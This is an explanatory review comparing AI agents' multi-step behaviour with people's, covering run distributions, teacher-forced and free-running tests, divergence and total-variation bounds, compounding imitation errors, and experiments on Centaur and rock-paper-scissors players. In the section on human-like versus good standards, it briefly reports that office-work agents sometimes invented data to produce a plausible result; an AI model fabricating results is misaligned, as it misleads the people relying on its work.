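# Comparing the multi-step behaviour of AI agents with that of people

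## What is being compared: runs, steps and human reference distributions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by acting, reading the result and acting again. It may navigate a website, play repeated rounds of a game, or write messages to a help desk. People do these things too, so researchers can give both the same task and compare what they do. Tests of agents usually score the outcome, and some check single choices against a person's. Other studies compare the whole attempt, from the first action to the last. An agent can choose much as people do at any one point and still behave unlike them over the whole attempt, and the usual scores may not show this.

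### Ten people and an agent buy a kettle

Say ten people each buy a kettle in the same web shop. The shop offers six actions: search, filter the results, open a product page, go back, add to basket, and pay. Five people search, open a kettle's page, add it to the basket and pay. Three search, filter, open a page, add and pay. The other two search, open one kettle's page, go back, open another, add that kettle and pay. An agent then does the task ten times and takes the first route every time.

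Each of these clicks is a *step*, which is one choice by a person or an agent. A *run* is all the steps of one attempt, in order, together with what appeared on the screen between them. Many papers call this a trajectory. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for the attempt and "transcript", "trace" or "trajectory" for its record. The *history* at a given step is everything that happened earlier in the run.

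A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines it the same way. The shoppers' policy has to be estimated from what they did. After the search, seven of the ten opened a product and three filtered, so the estimated probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Of the seven who opened a product straight away, five added it and two went back, which gives 5/7 and 2/7. Multiplying the probabilities along the first route gives 1 × 0.7 × 5/7 × 1 = 0.5, which matches the half of the shoppers who took that route.

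Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, write the same product in general form. For a given task and opening screen, the probability of a run is

$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here π is the policy, *a* the action at step *t*, *h* the history, and *E* the probability that the environment (the shop) returns the next screen *o*. The shop's response probabilities don't depend on who is acting, so the *E* terms cancel when we divide a run's probability under one agent by its probability under another, and the ratio depends only on their policies. An AI agent's policy depends on both the model and its harness, the software that prepares the model's input and carries out its actions. The same model may therefore act differently in another harness.

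The *human reference distribution* is the spread of runs that a stated group of people produces on the same task under the same conditions. In the shop, the proportions are 0.5 for the first route, 0.3 for the second and 0.2 for the third. All of the agent's runs follow the most common human route. As a set, though, its ten runs differ from the people's ten, because the agent never filters and never goes back. Checking whether an agent matches the distribution therefore requires a collection of runs, since a single run can only be judged typical or odd.

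Ten purchases are also a small sample, and a route that none of these ten people took may still be common. With only one purchase per person, we also can't tell whether three people in ten habitually filter or everyone filters three times in ten. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning task used to study this kind of difference: some people repeat whatever was rewarded last time, some plan ahead using knowledge of how the task works, and others mix the two. A model of the average participant would miss the people who use only one of these strategies.

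### Choosing the step, the people and the conditions

Steps are harder to define on a real computer than they were in the shop. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 human and 64 agent runs on 16 office tasks such as analysing data and designing a logo. The raw human recordings averaged 5,831 actions. Merging consecutive keypresses and scrolls, and joining pairs of quick clicks into double clicks, reduced that average to 981, compared with 34 for the agents. Much of the remaining gap comes from how actions are recorded, since one human "type" action might contain a short phrase and one agent "type" action an entire file. Any tool that counts or matches steps would therefore report a very large difference here that reveals little about behaviour.

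Defining steps more coarsely can help, but it can also change the result of the comparison. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) label each run at four levels: the physical operation (a click, a keypress), its function and consequence in the interface, the method it serves (such as "edit" or "search"), and the goal. They then score, from 0 to 100, how much two runs share the same short recurring patterns. For operations, an agent with mouse and keyboard scored 42.8 against sighted people, who scored 86.2 against one another. For methods, the agent scored 73.5 and the people 76.8. In the same recordings, then, the agent looks quite unlike people when the steps are operations, but nearly as similar to people as they are to each other when the steps are methods.

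A comparison should also state which group of people it uses. In the same study, navigation made up 70.8% of the actions of blind people using a screen reader and 39.7% of sighted people's, so an agent typical of one group would be unusual in the other. Researchers also choose which runs to include. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026), a paper on imitating computer users, compared agents' runs, including failed ones, with 339 successful runs by sighted people. That choice is defensible, but the human reference covers only how people behave when they succeed.

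In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to put people and an agent under the same conditions. Six people and an agent did 84 tasks in programs that run in a text terminal. They received the same task descriptions, worked on the same rendered screen, and could use only the keyboard. Each task began from a clean state. However, the people watched the screen continuously, while the agent received a capture of it at each turn. The agent also started every task with an empty memory, which no person can do, so Hu and colleagues shuffled the people's task order to limit what they carried over. All six people had more than five years of programming experience, so the reference distribution is one of experts.

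### Two ways to test a model

In a *teacher-forced test*, the model predicts a person's next choice from a recorded history. Each new prediction uses the person's actual history, regardless of what the model predicted before. In a *free-running test*, the model acts, the environment responds, and the model chooses its next action from a history of its own earlier choices. The names come from neural network training. *Professor Forcing* (2016) contrasts a network whose inputs are fixed to recorded data with one that generates its own inputs.

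In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) ran teacher-forced and free-running tests that differ only slightly in procedure. They tested Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. In both tests, the prompt opens with the task instructions and the first stimulus. The teacher-forced test then appends the participant's choice and feedback after each trial, while the free-running test appends the model's own choice and the feedback the model got.

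The scoring differs far more. A teacher-forced test checks the model's prediction against what the person did next. A common score is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's choice, and lower is better. Suppose a model of the kettle shoppers gives 0.8 to "open" and 0.2 to "filter" after the search. It scores 0.22 on each of the seven people who opened a product and 1.61 on each of the three who filtered, an average of 0.64. A model with the group's exact split of 0.7 and 0.3 would score 0.61. No model that gives all ten people the same probabilities can do better, because they made different choices after identical histories.

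A free run has no such key, because once the agent has opened a product that none of the ten people opened, there is no record of what a person would have done next. The tester can only compare many free runs with many human ones. The result then also depends on how the tester draws the agent's actions. Namazova and colleagues sampled each choice from the model's own probabilities. If the shop's tester instead always took the most likely action, even the model with the perfect 0.7 and 0.3 would open a product every time and never filter.

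It is useful to run both tests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, used both on the same models playing rock-paper-scissors, to distinguish models that cannot apply a rule even once from those that can but fail to keep applying it. Chi and colleagues used both on computer tasks. Their agents predicted 1,208 recorded human actions with the person's screens held fixed, and worked live for up to 30 steps on other tasks.

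"Open-loop" can have opposite meanings in cognitive modelling and in research on self-driving cars. Binz and colleagues, followed by Namazova and colleagues, use it for simulations in which the model's responses are fed back into the model, that is, free-running simulations. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it for scoring a driving system on situations that arose while an expert was driving, and *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, describes the same method as replaying logs. *Controllable AI* (2026), on language models, also applies the term to teacher forcing. The difference is probably that cognitive modellers mean the model is cut off from the human data, while driving researchers mean the car is cut off from the consequences of its steering. The terms "teacher-forced" and "free-running" avoid this ambiguity.

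Free runs cannot be scored step by step, so comparing them requires statistics for whole sequences. Sequence alignment compares the order of steps in two runs, and distances between distributions measure how much two sets of runs differ overall. Markov models describe how the next choice depends on what came before, and survival analysis describes timing, such as how far into a run people and agents give up.

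### What the comparison is for

Some researchers want agents to stand in for people, as participants in a psychology experiment or as customers trying out a product. This is the most demanding use. Namazova and colleagues argue that a stand-in need not explain human behaviour, just as a program can predict a protein's shape without modelling how it folds, but it must generate that behaviour without being fed human choices. It therefore needs free-running tests, and its runs must match the spread of human runs, including the mistakes. For example, a shop that wants to know where customers get lost learns little from an agent that never goes back. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that their agents usually reached the main goal but left out much of the correcting, help-seeking and recovering that people did on the way. Because of similar concerns, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced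 a benchmark's simulated customers with 451 real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*.

A product test can sometimes rely on a looser match between agent and people. Hu and colleagues wanted to know which tasks in a program take users the most effort. Tasks that took people many keystrokes tended to take the agent many as well (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be the identical order), although the mix of keys was quite different. That may be enough for ranking tasks by keyboard effort, but it would not be enough for finding the tasks people fail. Overall success rates were close, with the agent completing 82.9% of its runs and people 76.4% of their first attempts, but the rank correlation between their success rates on each task was only 0.35, with an interval that included zero.

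Predictability is another reason to care. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* that people can more easily anticipate a partner that reasons and acts as people do, and so work with it better and with less mental effort. A colleague watching the agent has to guess its next step from what it has done so far, so it matters a great deal how each choice depends on the history, while the spread of the whole population matters very little. An agent that reproduced the kettle shoppers' distribution exactly would be harder to predict than the one that always took the first route.

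Some comparisons aim only to describe behaviour. In the office-work study, Wang and colleagues compared agents with people to learn how agents work. The 2025 agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even visual design, for which people used ordinary graphical tools. This is worth knowing even if nobody wants agents to be more human. The comparison needs agents and people to do the same tasks, and a common vocabulary for describing their steps.

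### Human-like and good are different standards

Behaving differently from people is not in itself a fault. Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" systems, which are as accurate as people, from "human-like" ones, which resemble people in their errors, uncertainty and variety. They asked 117 people to answer questions from nine AI benchmarks, on subjects such as irony and moral permissibility, and the answers matched the official label 69.7% of the time on average. A model that always gave the official label would score perfectly but disagree with the participants on about three trials in ten. Ying and colleagues argue that the spread of human answers is the right standard for subjective questions like these. In theorem proving or programming, copying human mistakes may do harm.

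The same holds for whole runs. In the study by Hu and colleagues, deletion keys made up 8.2% of people's keyboard input and 0.9% of the agent's. The agent may have mistyped less or left more mistakes uncorrected; the key counts alone don't show which. If it mistyped less, it imitates human typing poorly but can use the program perfectly well. In the office-work study, the agents finished 88.3% faster than people and sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result. A measure of distance from the human runs could register either departure from how people worked, but someone would have to check the finished work to tell them apart.

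## Why agreement at each step can leave whole runs different

Single choices are easier to compare than whole runs, so a researcher may use an agent's steps to judge whether its runs will be human-like. This works only if the agent gives every action the same probability as people do after every history. An agent can use each action as often as people do, or usually predict their next action correctly, and still produce different runs.

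### What it can mean to match people at a step

Pooled action frequencies, the share of each kind of action counted over all steps regardless of order, can be the same for people and an agent even when their whole runs differ. For example, a task might have two steps, each of which can be done with the mouse or the keyboard. Half of the people use the mouse twice and half use the keyboard twice, while the agent picks a device at random at each step. Each device then accounts for half of the actions by both the people and the agent, even if we count the first and second steps separately. But the agent switches device in half of its runs, and none of the people do.

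*UProp*, a method for estimating how uncertain an agent's decisions are (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025), splits the uncertainty about a choice into the part that remains once the earlier choices are known and the information that the earlier choices carry about it. For the people with the mouse and keyboard, the first choice determines the second, so all of the uncertainty about the second choice is inherited from the first. The agent's second choice doesn't depend on its first, so none of its uncertainty is inherited. The frequencies reflect only the total uncertainty, which is one bit for both.

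Accuracy in naming the next action fails for a different reason. Suppose people choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 at every step, whatever has happened before, and the agent always chooses A. In a teacher-forced test the agent is right 70% of the time. No predictor can do better, because one that names A with probability *q* is right with probability 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is largest when *q* = 1. But when the agent runs freely for ten steps, it always produces ten A's, whereas a person does so with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. On average, a person chooses B three times in ten steps.

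If people choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 at every step, regardless of earlier steps, an agent that chooses with the same probabilities will produce the same distribution of runs. However, it will predict a person's next action correctly only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An agent that always chooses A will be correct 70% of the time, so selecting by accuracy favours the agent whose runs are less like people's. The average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the agent gave to the action the person took, avoids this mistake. Lower scores are better, and the agent that always chooses A gets an infinite score the first time a person chooses B, because it gave B a probability of zero.

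If the agent's probabilities equal people's after every history, whole runs must also be equally probable for both, because a run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Only histories that people can produce need checking, since an agent that matches people on all of these never reaches any others. But the histories must be complete. In the mouse-and-keyboard task, a person uses the mouse at the second step if and only if they used it at the first, and an agent that forgot its first choice could not reproduce this.

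### How small differences add up

Exact agreement after every history is too much to hope for, so it matters how fast small differences accumulate. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* gives a simple answer. Write *P* for the distribution of human runs and *Q* for the distribution of the agent's. The divergence between them is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{\text{runs}} P(\text{run}) \ln \frac{P(\text{run})}{Q(\text{run})}$$

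For each human run, we take the log of how many times more probable it is under people's policy than under the agent's, then average over human runs. The result is zero if the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

To get from runs to steps, write each run's probability as a product. The environment's factors cancel in the ratio, and the log of the remaining product is a sum with one term per step, ln[π_H(*a* | *h*) / π_A(*a* | *h*)], where π_H is people's policy and π_A the agent's. We then average each term in two stages. Averaging over the person's next choice, with the history held fixed, gives the divergence between the two policies at that history. Averaging that over the histories people reach at step *t* gives the step's contribution. The total is

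$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \text{people}}\Big[ D\big(\pi_H(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_A(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

This is the chain rule. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves it in this form for language models, treating each token (a word or part of one) as a step.

For example, suppose people choose A with probability 0.50 in each round of a game and the agent chooses it with probability 0.55. The divergence per round is 0.5 ln(0.50/0.55) + 0.5 ln(0.50/0.45), or about 0.005 nats. Over 100 rounds, the total is about 0.5 nats.

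The formula uses human histories, so a teacher-forced test can estimate the divergence between whole runs. The estimate is the number of steps times the difference between the model's average −log *p* and the lowest average any model could reach. For the kettle shoppers, the model that gave opening a product a probability of 0.8 scored 0.64, and the best possible score was 0.61, so the divergence at that step was about 0.03 nats. With real people, researchers rarely know the best possible score. The estimate also holds only if the agent, when it acts alone, draws its actions from the same probabilities that the test scored.

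Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence in nats, which is hard to picture, into a limit on the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. That distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. For the 100 rounds in this example, the limit is 0.50 and the true distance is about 0.38. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) uses a practical interpretation of the distance: if a run is equally likely to come from either source, the best possible guesser is right with probability one half of (1 + the distance). That guesser could tell the agent from a person 52.5% of the time from a single round and about 69% of the time from 100 rounds.

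### The chance that two runs part

Total variation distance also has a step-by-step bound, which rests on an equivalent definition of the distance. Under this definition, it is the probability that two outcomes, one drawn from each distribution, differ when the draws are linked so that they match as often as possible. The definition appears, for example, in *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a paper on statistical physics.

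Imagine a person and the agent doing a task side by side, with their choices linked in this way. As long as they have made the same choices and seen the same screens, they share a history. At the next step they part with a probability equal to the distance between their policies at that history. Once they have parted we count the runs as different, whatever happens afterwards. The chance that they ever part is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so

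$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \text{people}}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_H(\cdot \mid h_t),\, \pi_A(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the policies differ by at most 0.02 at every history, and a run has 50 steps. Adding the differences across steps only shows that the distance between whole runs is at most 1, which is true of any two policies. Multiplying the chances of agreement gives a tighter bound. If two runs are paired so that they agree as often as possible at each step, they agree at all 50 steps with probability at least 0.98⁵⁰, about 0.36, so the distance is at most 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, about 0.64.

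This figure is a ceiling, and the true distance can be far below it. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) constructs pairs of cases with independent steps and the same gap at each step, but very different distances over the whole run. Applied to 50 steps with a gap of 0.02, the construction gives a distance equal to the ceiling of 0.64 when people never empty their basket and the agent does so with probability 0.02 at each step, because a single such click identifies the agent. The distance is only about 0.11 when people choose A with probability 0.49 and the agent with probability 0.51, because each choice reveals little about who made it.

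An agent that sometimes does what no person does is much easier to tell from people than one that makes a common choice slightly more often than they do. For repeated independent choices between two options, Avital and colleagues show that the distance between the agent's runs and people's grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps while both options are common, until it nears its limit of 1. If one option is so rare that most runs don't contain it, the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. The size of the gap at each step doesn't determine which pattern applies. Kontorovich proves that the range between any lower and upper bounds calculated from those gaps alone must widen with the square root of the number of steps.

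An upper bound can become too large to be useful when runs are long. Li and colleagues study a problem in training language models, where the copy of a model that writes the responses differs slightly from the copy that receives the updates. They bound the error in the estimated gain from an update when the reward for a response lies between 0 and 1. With 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical bound is 1,677. The best of their new bounds in this example is 8.2, or 4.1 with separate information about total variation. These are large improvements, but with rewards between 0 and 1, even a bound of 4.1 doesn't rule out any error that would matter. A large bound is not evidence of a large difference, so researchers have to compare the runs themselves to learn how much they differ.

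### How one mistake can lead to many

Total variation treats two runs as different from the moment they part, and it doesn't record how badly things go afterwards. Research on imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert from recorded runs, has studied what follows a departure. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's next action from the recorded situation, much as a teacher-forced test scores it. The case against relying on this has four premises:

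1. The learner makes some mistakes even in the situations that the expert met.
2. Its actions affect what it sees next, so a mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went.
3. The recordings contain no guidance for such places, so it is more likely to make another mistake there.
4. It may not find its way back.

In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a car in a video game, steered by a policy learned from a person's driving. The policy steers slightly wrong and the car drifts towards the edge of the road. Few of the training images show the road from there, so the policy steers worse and the car often drives off. Overfitting did not explain this, because the policy predicted the driver's steering about as well on new recordings as on its training data. It still failed three or four times per lap, and more recordings did not fix this. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning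 and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the expert also supplies the right action for situations the learner itself has reached. With the same number of examples, DAgger soon brought the failures close to zero.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learner's extra loss can grow with the square of the run's length. A short argument for this uses the bound on total variation. Suppose a run has *T* steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the learner errs with average probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, the total variation distance between its runs and the expert's is at most *T*ε. A run's total loss is at most *T*, so the learner's extra loss is at most *T* × *T*ε =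 *T*²ε.

In some tasks, one mistake can make every later step wrong. Suppose the learner errs with probability 0.01 at each step until its first mistake and then gets every later step wrong. On average, it makes about 2.0 mistakes in 20 steps and 7.2 in 40, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4. An early mistake does more harm because it affects more of the run. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about training language models and proposes limits on divergence that depend on a token's position in the response.

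The fourth premise often fails, however. For example, a shopper who opens the wrong product can go back. Ross and colleagues prove that if the expert could take over after any single wrong action and finish at an extra cost of at most *u*, the learner's total extra cost is at most *uT*ε, which for a fixed *u* grows only in proportion to length. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, so the expert's recordings alone are not enough to measure it.

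### When next-step training is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute that behaviour cloning must do worse on longer runs in this way. They consider training with the loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the policy gives to the recorded action at each step. Adding this loss over the steps of a run gives the negative log of the product of the step probabilities. The policy with the lowest total loss over single steps is therefore also the one that makes the recorded runs as a whole most probable.

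The squared Hellinger distance is the sum over all runs of (√*P* − √*Q*)². If the learner chooses among a finite set of policies that includes the expert's, this distance is at most 2 ln(*N*/δ)/*n* with probability at least 1 − δ, where *N* is the number of policies and *n* is the number of recorded runs. With 1,000 policies and 1,000 recordings, it is at most 0.02 with 95% confidence, however long the runs are. For an expert who never varies, the learner's extra cost is at most four times this distance multiplied by the largest total cost of a run. This upper limit grows in proportion to run length if every step can cost one unit, but doesn't grow if the total cost has a fixed limit.

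Both results are correct, but they start from different assumptions. Ross and Bagnell ask how much harm a policy can do if all we know is its average error per step. Foster and colleagues ask how well a learner does when it trains with a particular loss and chooses from a set of policies that contains the right one. Their bound also requires that the size of this set not grow with the length of the run, which usually means the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If each step has separate parameters, the bound again includes a factor for the run's length.

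The assumption that the set contains the expert's policy is the most contentious. Bagnell had called it "far too strict" in general. Foster and colleagues satisfied this assumption in their experiments by giving the learner the same kind of neural network as the expert. Longer runs then had little harmful effect on results in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. Results did get worse with longer strings in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because the expert's policy became more complex as the strings grew.

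In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the assumption fails, for example when the expert's choices depend on the whole history but the learner's depend only on the current state. They give cases where a policy available to the learner stays close to the expert over whole runs, but training on −log *p* selects a different one. The selected policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert grows in proportion to run length until it nears its limit. No other loss that adds up separate scores for each step can always avoid this growth. A method that fits whole runs can in principle, but it is impractical to compute.

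A further difficulty is that people don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that when an expert varies like this and every step can carry a penalty, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the run's length, even if the learner can consult the expert during training.

Most of the agents that researchers compare with people were never trained to copy those particular people, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Centaur, which was trained on human choices, comes closer, but nobody knows whether any setting of its parameters matches the human policy. The chain rule and the bound on total variation don't need that assumption and apply to any agent. Researchers therefore have to measure whether errors compound in a given task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents in long tasks, describes failures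 that single-step benchmarks miss, such as losing track of an earlier decision or drifting from the goal. Compounding errors would produce such failures, but a poor memory system or harness could too, and people also lose track of things.

### Low accuracy with human-like runs

An agent can also match people's individual steps poorly and still produce human-like runs. Suppose people fill in a form with five fields, and all 120 possible orders are equally likely. The best predictor of a person's next field is right one time in five at the first step, one in four at the second, and so on until the last step, where only one field remains. Its average accuracy is 46%. An agent that also picks a random order scores the same 46%, even though its runs have exactly the same distribution as people's.

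The same would be true of a second person who had to guess the next field. Requiring whole runs to match would be even stricter, since two people fill in the form in the same order only once in 120 attempts. The same problem arises in Foster and colleagues' proofs. For experts who never vary, they measure the chance that two policies choose differently at some point in a run. For an expert who does vary, this chance is above zero even when the expert is compared with itself.

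An agent that always fills in the form from top to bottom also scores 46%, because the person is equally likely to choose any of the empty fields next. But only one in 120 human runs follows that order, so the agent's total variation distance from people is 0.99, compared with zero for the agent that picks a random order.

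## Predicting a person's next choice and acting alone: experiments that separate the two

Testing the same model in both teacher-forced and free-running conditions shows how far its predictions diverge from its own behaviour. Much of the debate about this gap concerns Centaur, the language model that Binz and colleagues trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

### Centaur's predictions and its first free runs

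Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. They wrote out 160 experiments as text and trained the new parameters to predict only the participants' choices. The data came from about 60,000 people, and the researchers reserved a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing.

On those held-out people, Centaur's average −log *p* was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for unmodified Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. A model that always gave the person's actual choice a probability of 0.64 would score 0.44. The equivalent probabilities are 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments they covered.

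These are teacher-forced results, but Binz and colleagues also let Centaur run freely in three tasks. In one, the horizon task, a player chooses between two slot machines, making four instructed choices and then either one or six free ones. Trying the less familiar machine is worth more with six free choices, because the player can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur's average reward was 54.12 (standard deviation 2.89) and people's was 52.78 (2.90), and a statistical test supported the claim that the averages differ by less than 3 points. Centaur and people also sought information to a similar degree.

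In the two-step task, which distinguishes repeating rewarded choices from planning, Centaur's runs, like people's, included each strategy alone and mixtures of the two. In the third task, players predict what another player will choose in economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% of the time about artificial agents. People are also worse at predicting artificial agents.

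The two-step result is the most impressive of these because it concerns the spread of strategies as well as an average. However, Binz and colleagues compared summaries of each run, such as average reward, and did not compare how choices changed within a run. Centaur's training data also included versions of the horizon and two-step tasks.

### A model that only repeats itself

Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices change during a run. In one of their tasks, reversal learning, a player chooses 100 times between two slot machines. For the first 50 trials, machine 1 pays out 80% of the time and machine 2 pays out 20%. Then the odds swap without warning, and a good player notices and switches machines.

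The comparison was a repetition model, which repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability, otherwise picks the other machine, and ignores rewards. An example shows why it predicts well. If a person chooses machine 1 for 55 trials and then machine 2 for the remaining 45, 98 of the 99 choices after the first repeat the one before. The best-fitting repetition model therefore repeats with probability 98/99, and its average −log *p* is about 0.056, whereas guessing at random would score 0.69. It predicts badly only on the trial where the person switches. From the next trial on, it predicts well again by copying the person's new choice from the history, so only the person has to learn.

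When the same model runs alone, with nobody to copy, it stays with its starting machine for 99 trials on average. If it does switch, the timing is unrelated to the reversal.

This is consistent with the chain rule for divergence. If people always switched at that point, a perfect model would score zero, so all of the repetition model's 0.056 is divergence. Over 99 trials the total is about 5.6 nats, so the model would produce the person's run about once in 270 attempts. The average per trial looks small because one very bad prediction is averaged with 98 good ones.

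### Centaur in the reversal task

The choices that the models had to predict in this task came from a program and not from people. Namazova and colleagues used a Rescorla–Wagner learner, a standard model of learning from reward. It keeps an estimate *V* of each machine's value and updates the estimate for the chosen machine after each trial:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here *r* is 1 for a payout and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5, so the estimate moves halfway towards the latest result. Both estimates start at 0.5. A payout raises one to 0.75, and a failure on the next try lowers it to 0.375. The learner chooses machine 1 with probability

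$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.5\,(V_1 - V_2)}}$$

With estimates of 0.8 and 0.2, it picks the better machine 82% of the time.

Centaur predicted this learner's choices better than Llama did, but when the two models ran freely, Llama behaved more like the learner. Centaur showed only a weak reversal. In some of its 32 runs, it chose machine 1 on every trial after the first few. In others, it chose machine 1 between 40% and 60% of the time, much as random choice would.

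One plausible explanation is that training on human histories rewards a model for relying on the previous choice, because people often repeat their choices. In a free run the previous choice is the model's own, and relying on it can make the model keep repeating the same choice. Namazova and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not explain the runs that looked like guessing.

Because the data were synthetic, the experiment can't measure how much Centaur's behaviour differs from people's on this task. A learner with a different α would have changed its choices faster or slower after the reversal. But people do change their choices within several trials of such a reversal, so a run that never changes is also unlike a person's.

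### Tests against people: the horizon task and card sorting

For the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues used data from 31 people. Centaur predicted free choices about as well as a Rescorla–Wagner model fitted to the task, although this comparison used only six held-out participants. In free runs, they measured how often each player chose the better machine. People choose it less often when many choices remain, because they are exploring, and more often towards the end. Centaur showed neither this effect of the horizon nor a comparable rise towards the end.

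Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task. The two findings may be compatible, because Centaur could explore as much as people overall, and earn a similar average reward, without exploring more when six choices remain. The horizon task was designed to measure that adjustment.

Centaur had no training on the remaining task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. The player gets the message "repeat" or "switch" after each card, and the rule changes from time to time. The human data came from 375 undergraduates. Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with a specialised four-parameter model that keeps an attention weight for each of the three rules and shifts the weights after every message. With the fitted values, a "repeat" moves the weights almost all the way towards the rule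 that has just worked, while a "switch" moves them about two-thirds of the way towards the others.

The specialised model did better than Centaur both at predicting held-out students and at running freely. Centaur more often kept to a rule after being told to switch, and more often abandoned a rule that was working. The scoring method, if anything, favoured Centaur, because the specialised model had to use one set of parameters for everyone, whereas psychologists normally fit such a model to each participant separately. A teacher-forced test alone would have revealed Centaur's weakness on this task.

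### Predicting choices without knowing the task

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked how much of Centaur's predictive success depends on understanding the task. They took the four tasks on which it predicts people best and changed the text it received. In one version they deleted the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. In the most extreme version they kept only the participant's choices, so Centaur received a string of key presses with no stimuli or rewards.

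Without instructions, or with the misleading ones, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the key presses, it beat them on two of the four. It predicted significantly better with the full text, so it was using some of the information about the task.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur exploits superficial statistical cues, such as whether a participant's responses tend to repeat or alternate. The word "superficial" is debatable, because a tendency to repeat is a real feature of human behaviour and a good predictor should use it. But the repetition model uses the same feature. A person's key presses carry traces of what that person saw and learned, which are missing in a free run. Liu and Ding's result therefore helps to explain how Centaur could predict well and act poorly, but they ran only teacher-forced tests, which don't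 measure how it acts.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it predicts behaviour without proposing any mental mechanism. They also point out that Centaur reads a written account of each experiment, while the original participants often saw pictures and worked under time limits. Nobody has given people the written version, so some of the difference between Centaur and people could come from the format.

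### Players whose rules are known

Researchers never know the true rule behind human choices. In the rock-paper-scissors study, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using programmed players. Because the language models were compared with programs, the results show whether the models can keep following a rule, not whether they resemble people.

Some players draw each move at random with fixed probabilities. Others react to the opponent's last move, for example by copying it or playing the move that would have beaten it. In the main experiment, a model read 1,000 rounds between one player of each kind, named both strategies from a list, and wrote out the next 1,000 rounds. Wang and colleagues ran 120 such games with each of four models available in April 2026. A perfect score is possible in the teacher-forced version because a reactive player's rule allows only one move.

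| Teacher-forced accuracy | DeepSeek Reasoner | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 93.3% | 82.5% | 54.2% | 52.5% |
| Games where the model had named the player correctly | 97.2% | 89.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek Chat often failed to apply the rule for even one step when given the correct history, which is enough to explain their poor free runs. For DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-5, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the free-running error to difficulty in sustaining the rule. Yet rule-following declined only a little over 1,000 generated rounds. In the stronger models it fell slightly in the early rounds and then levelled off, and in the weaker ones it stayed mostly flat. Most of the error arose near the start, which counts against the idea that free runs must drift further from their target the longer they last.

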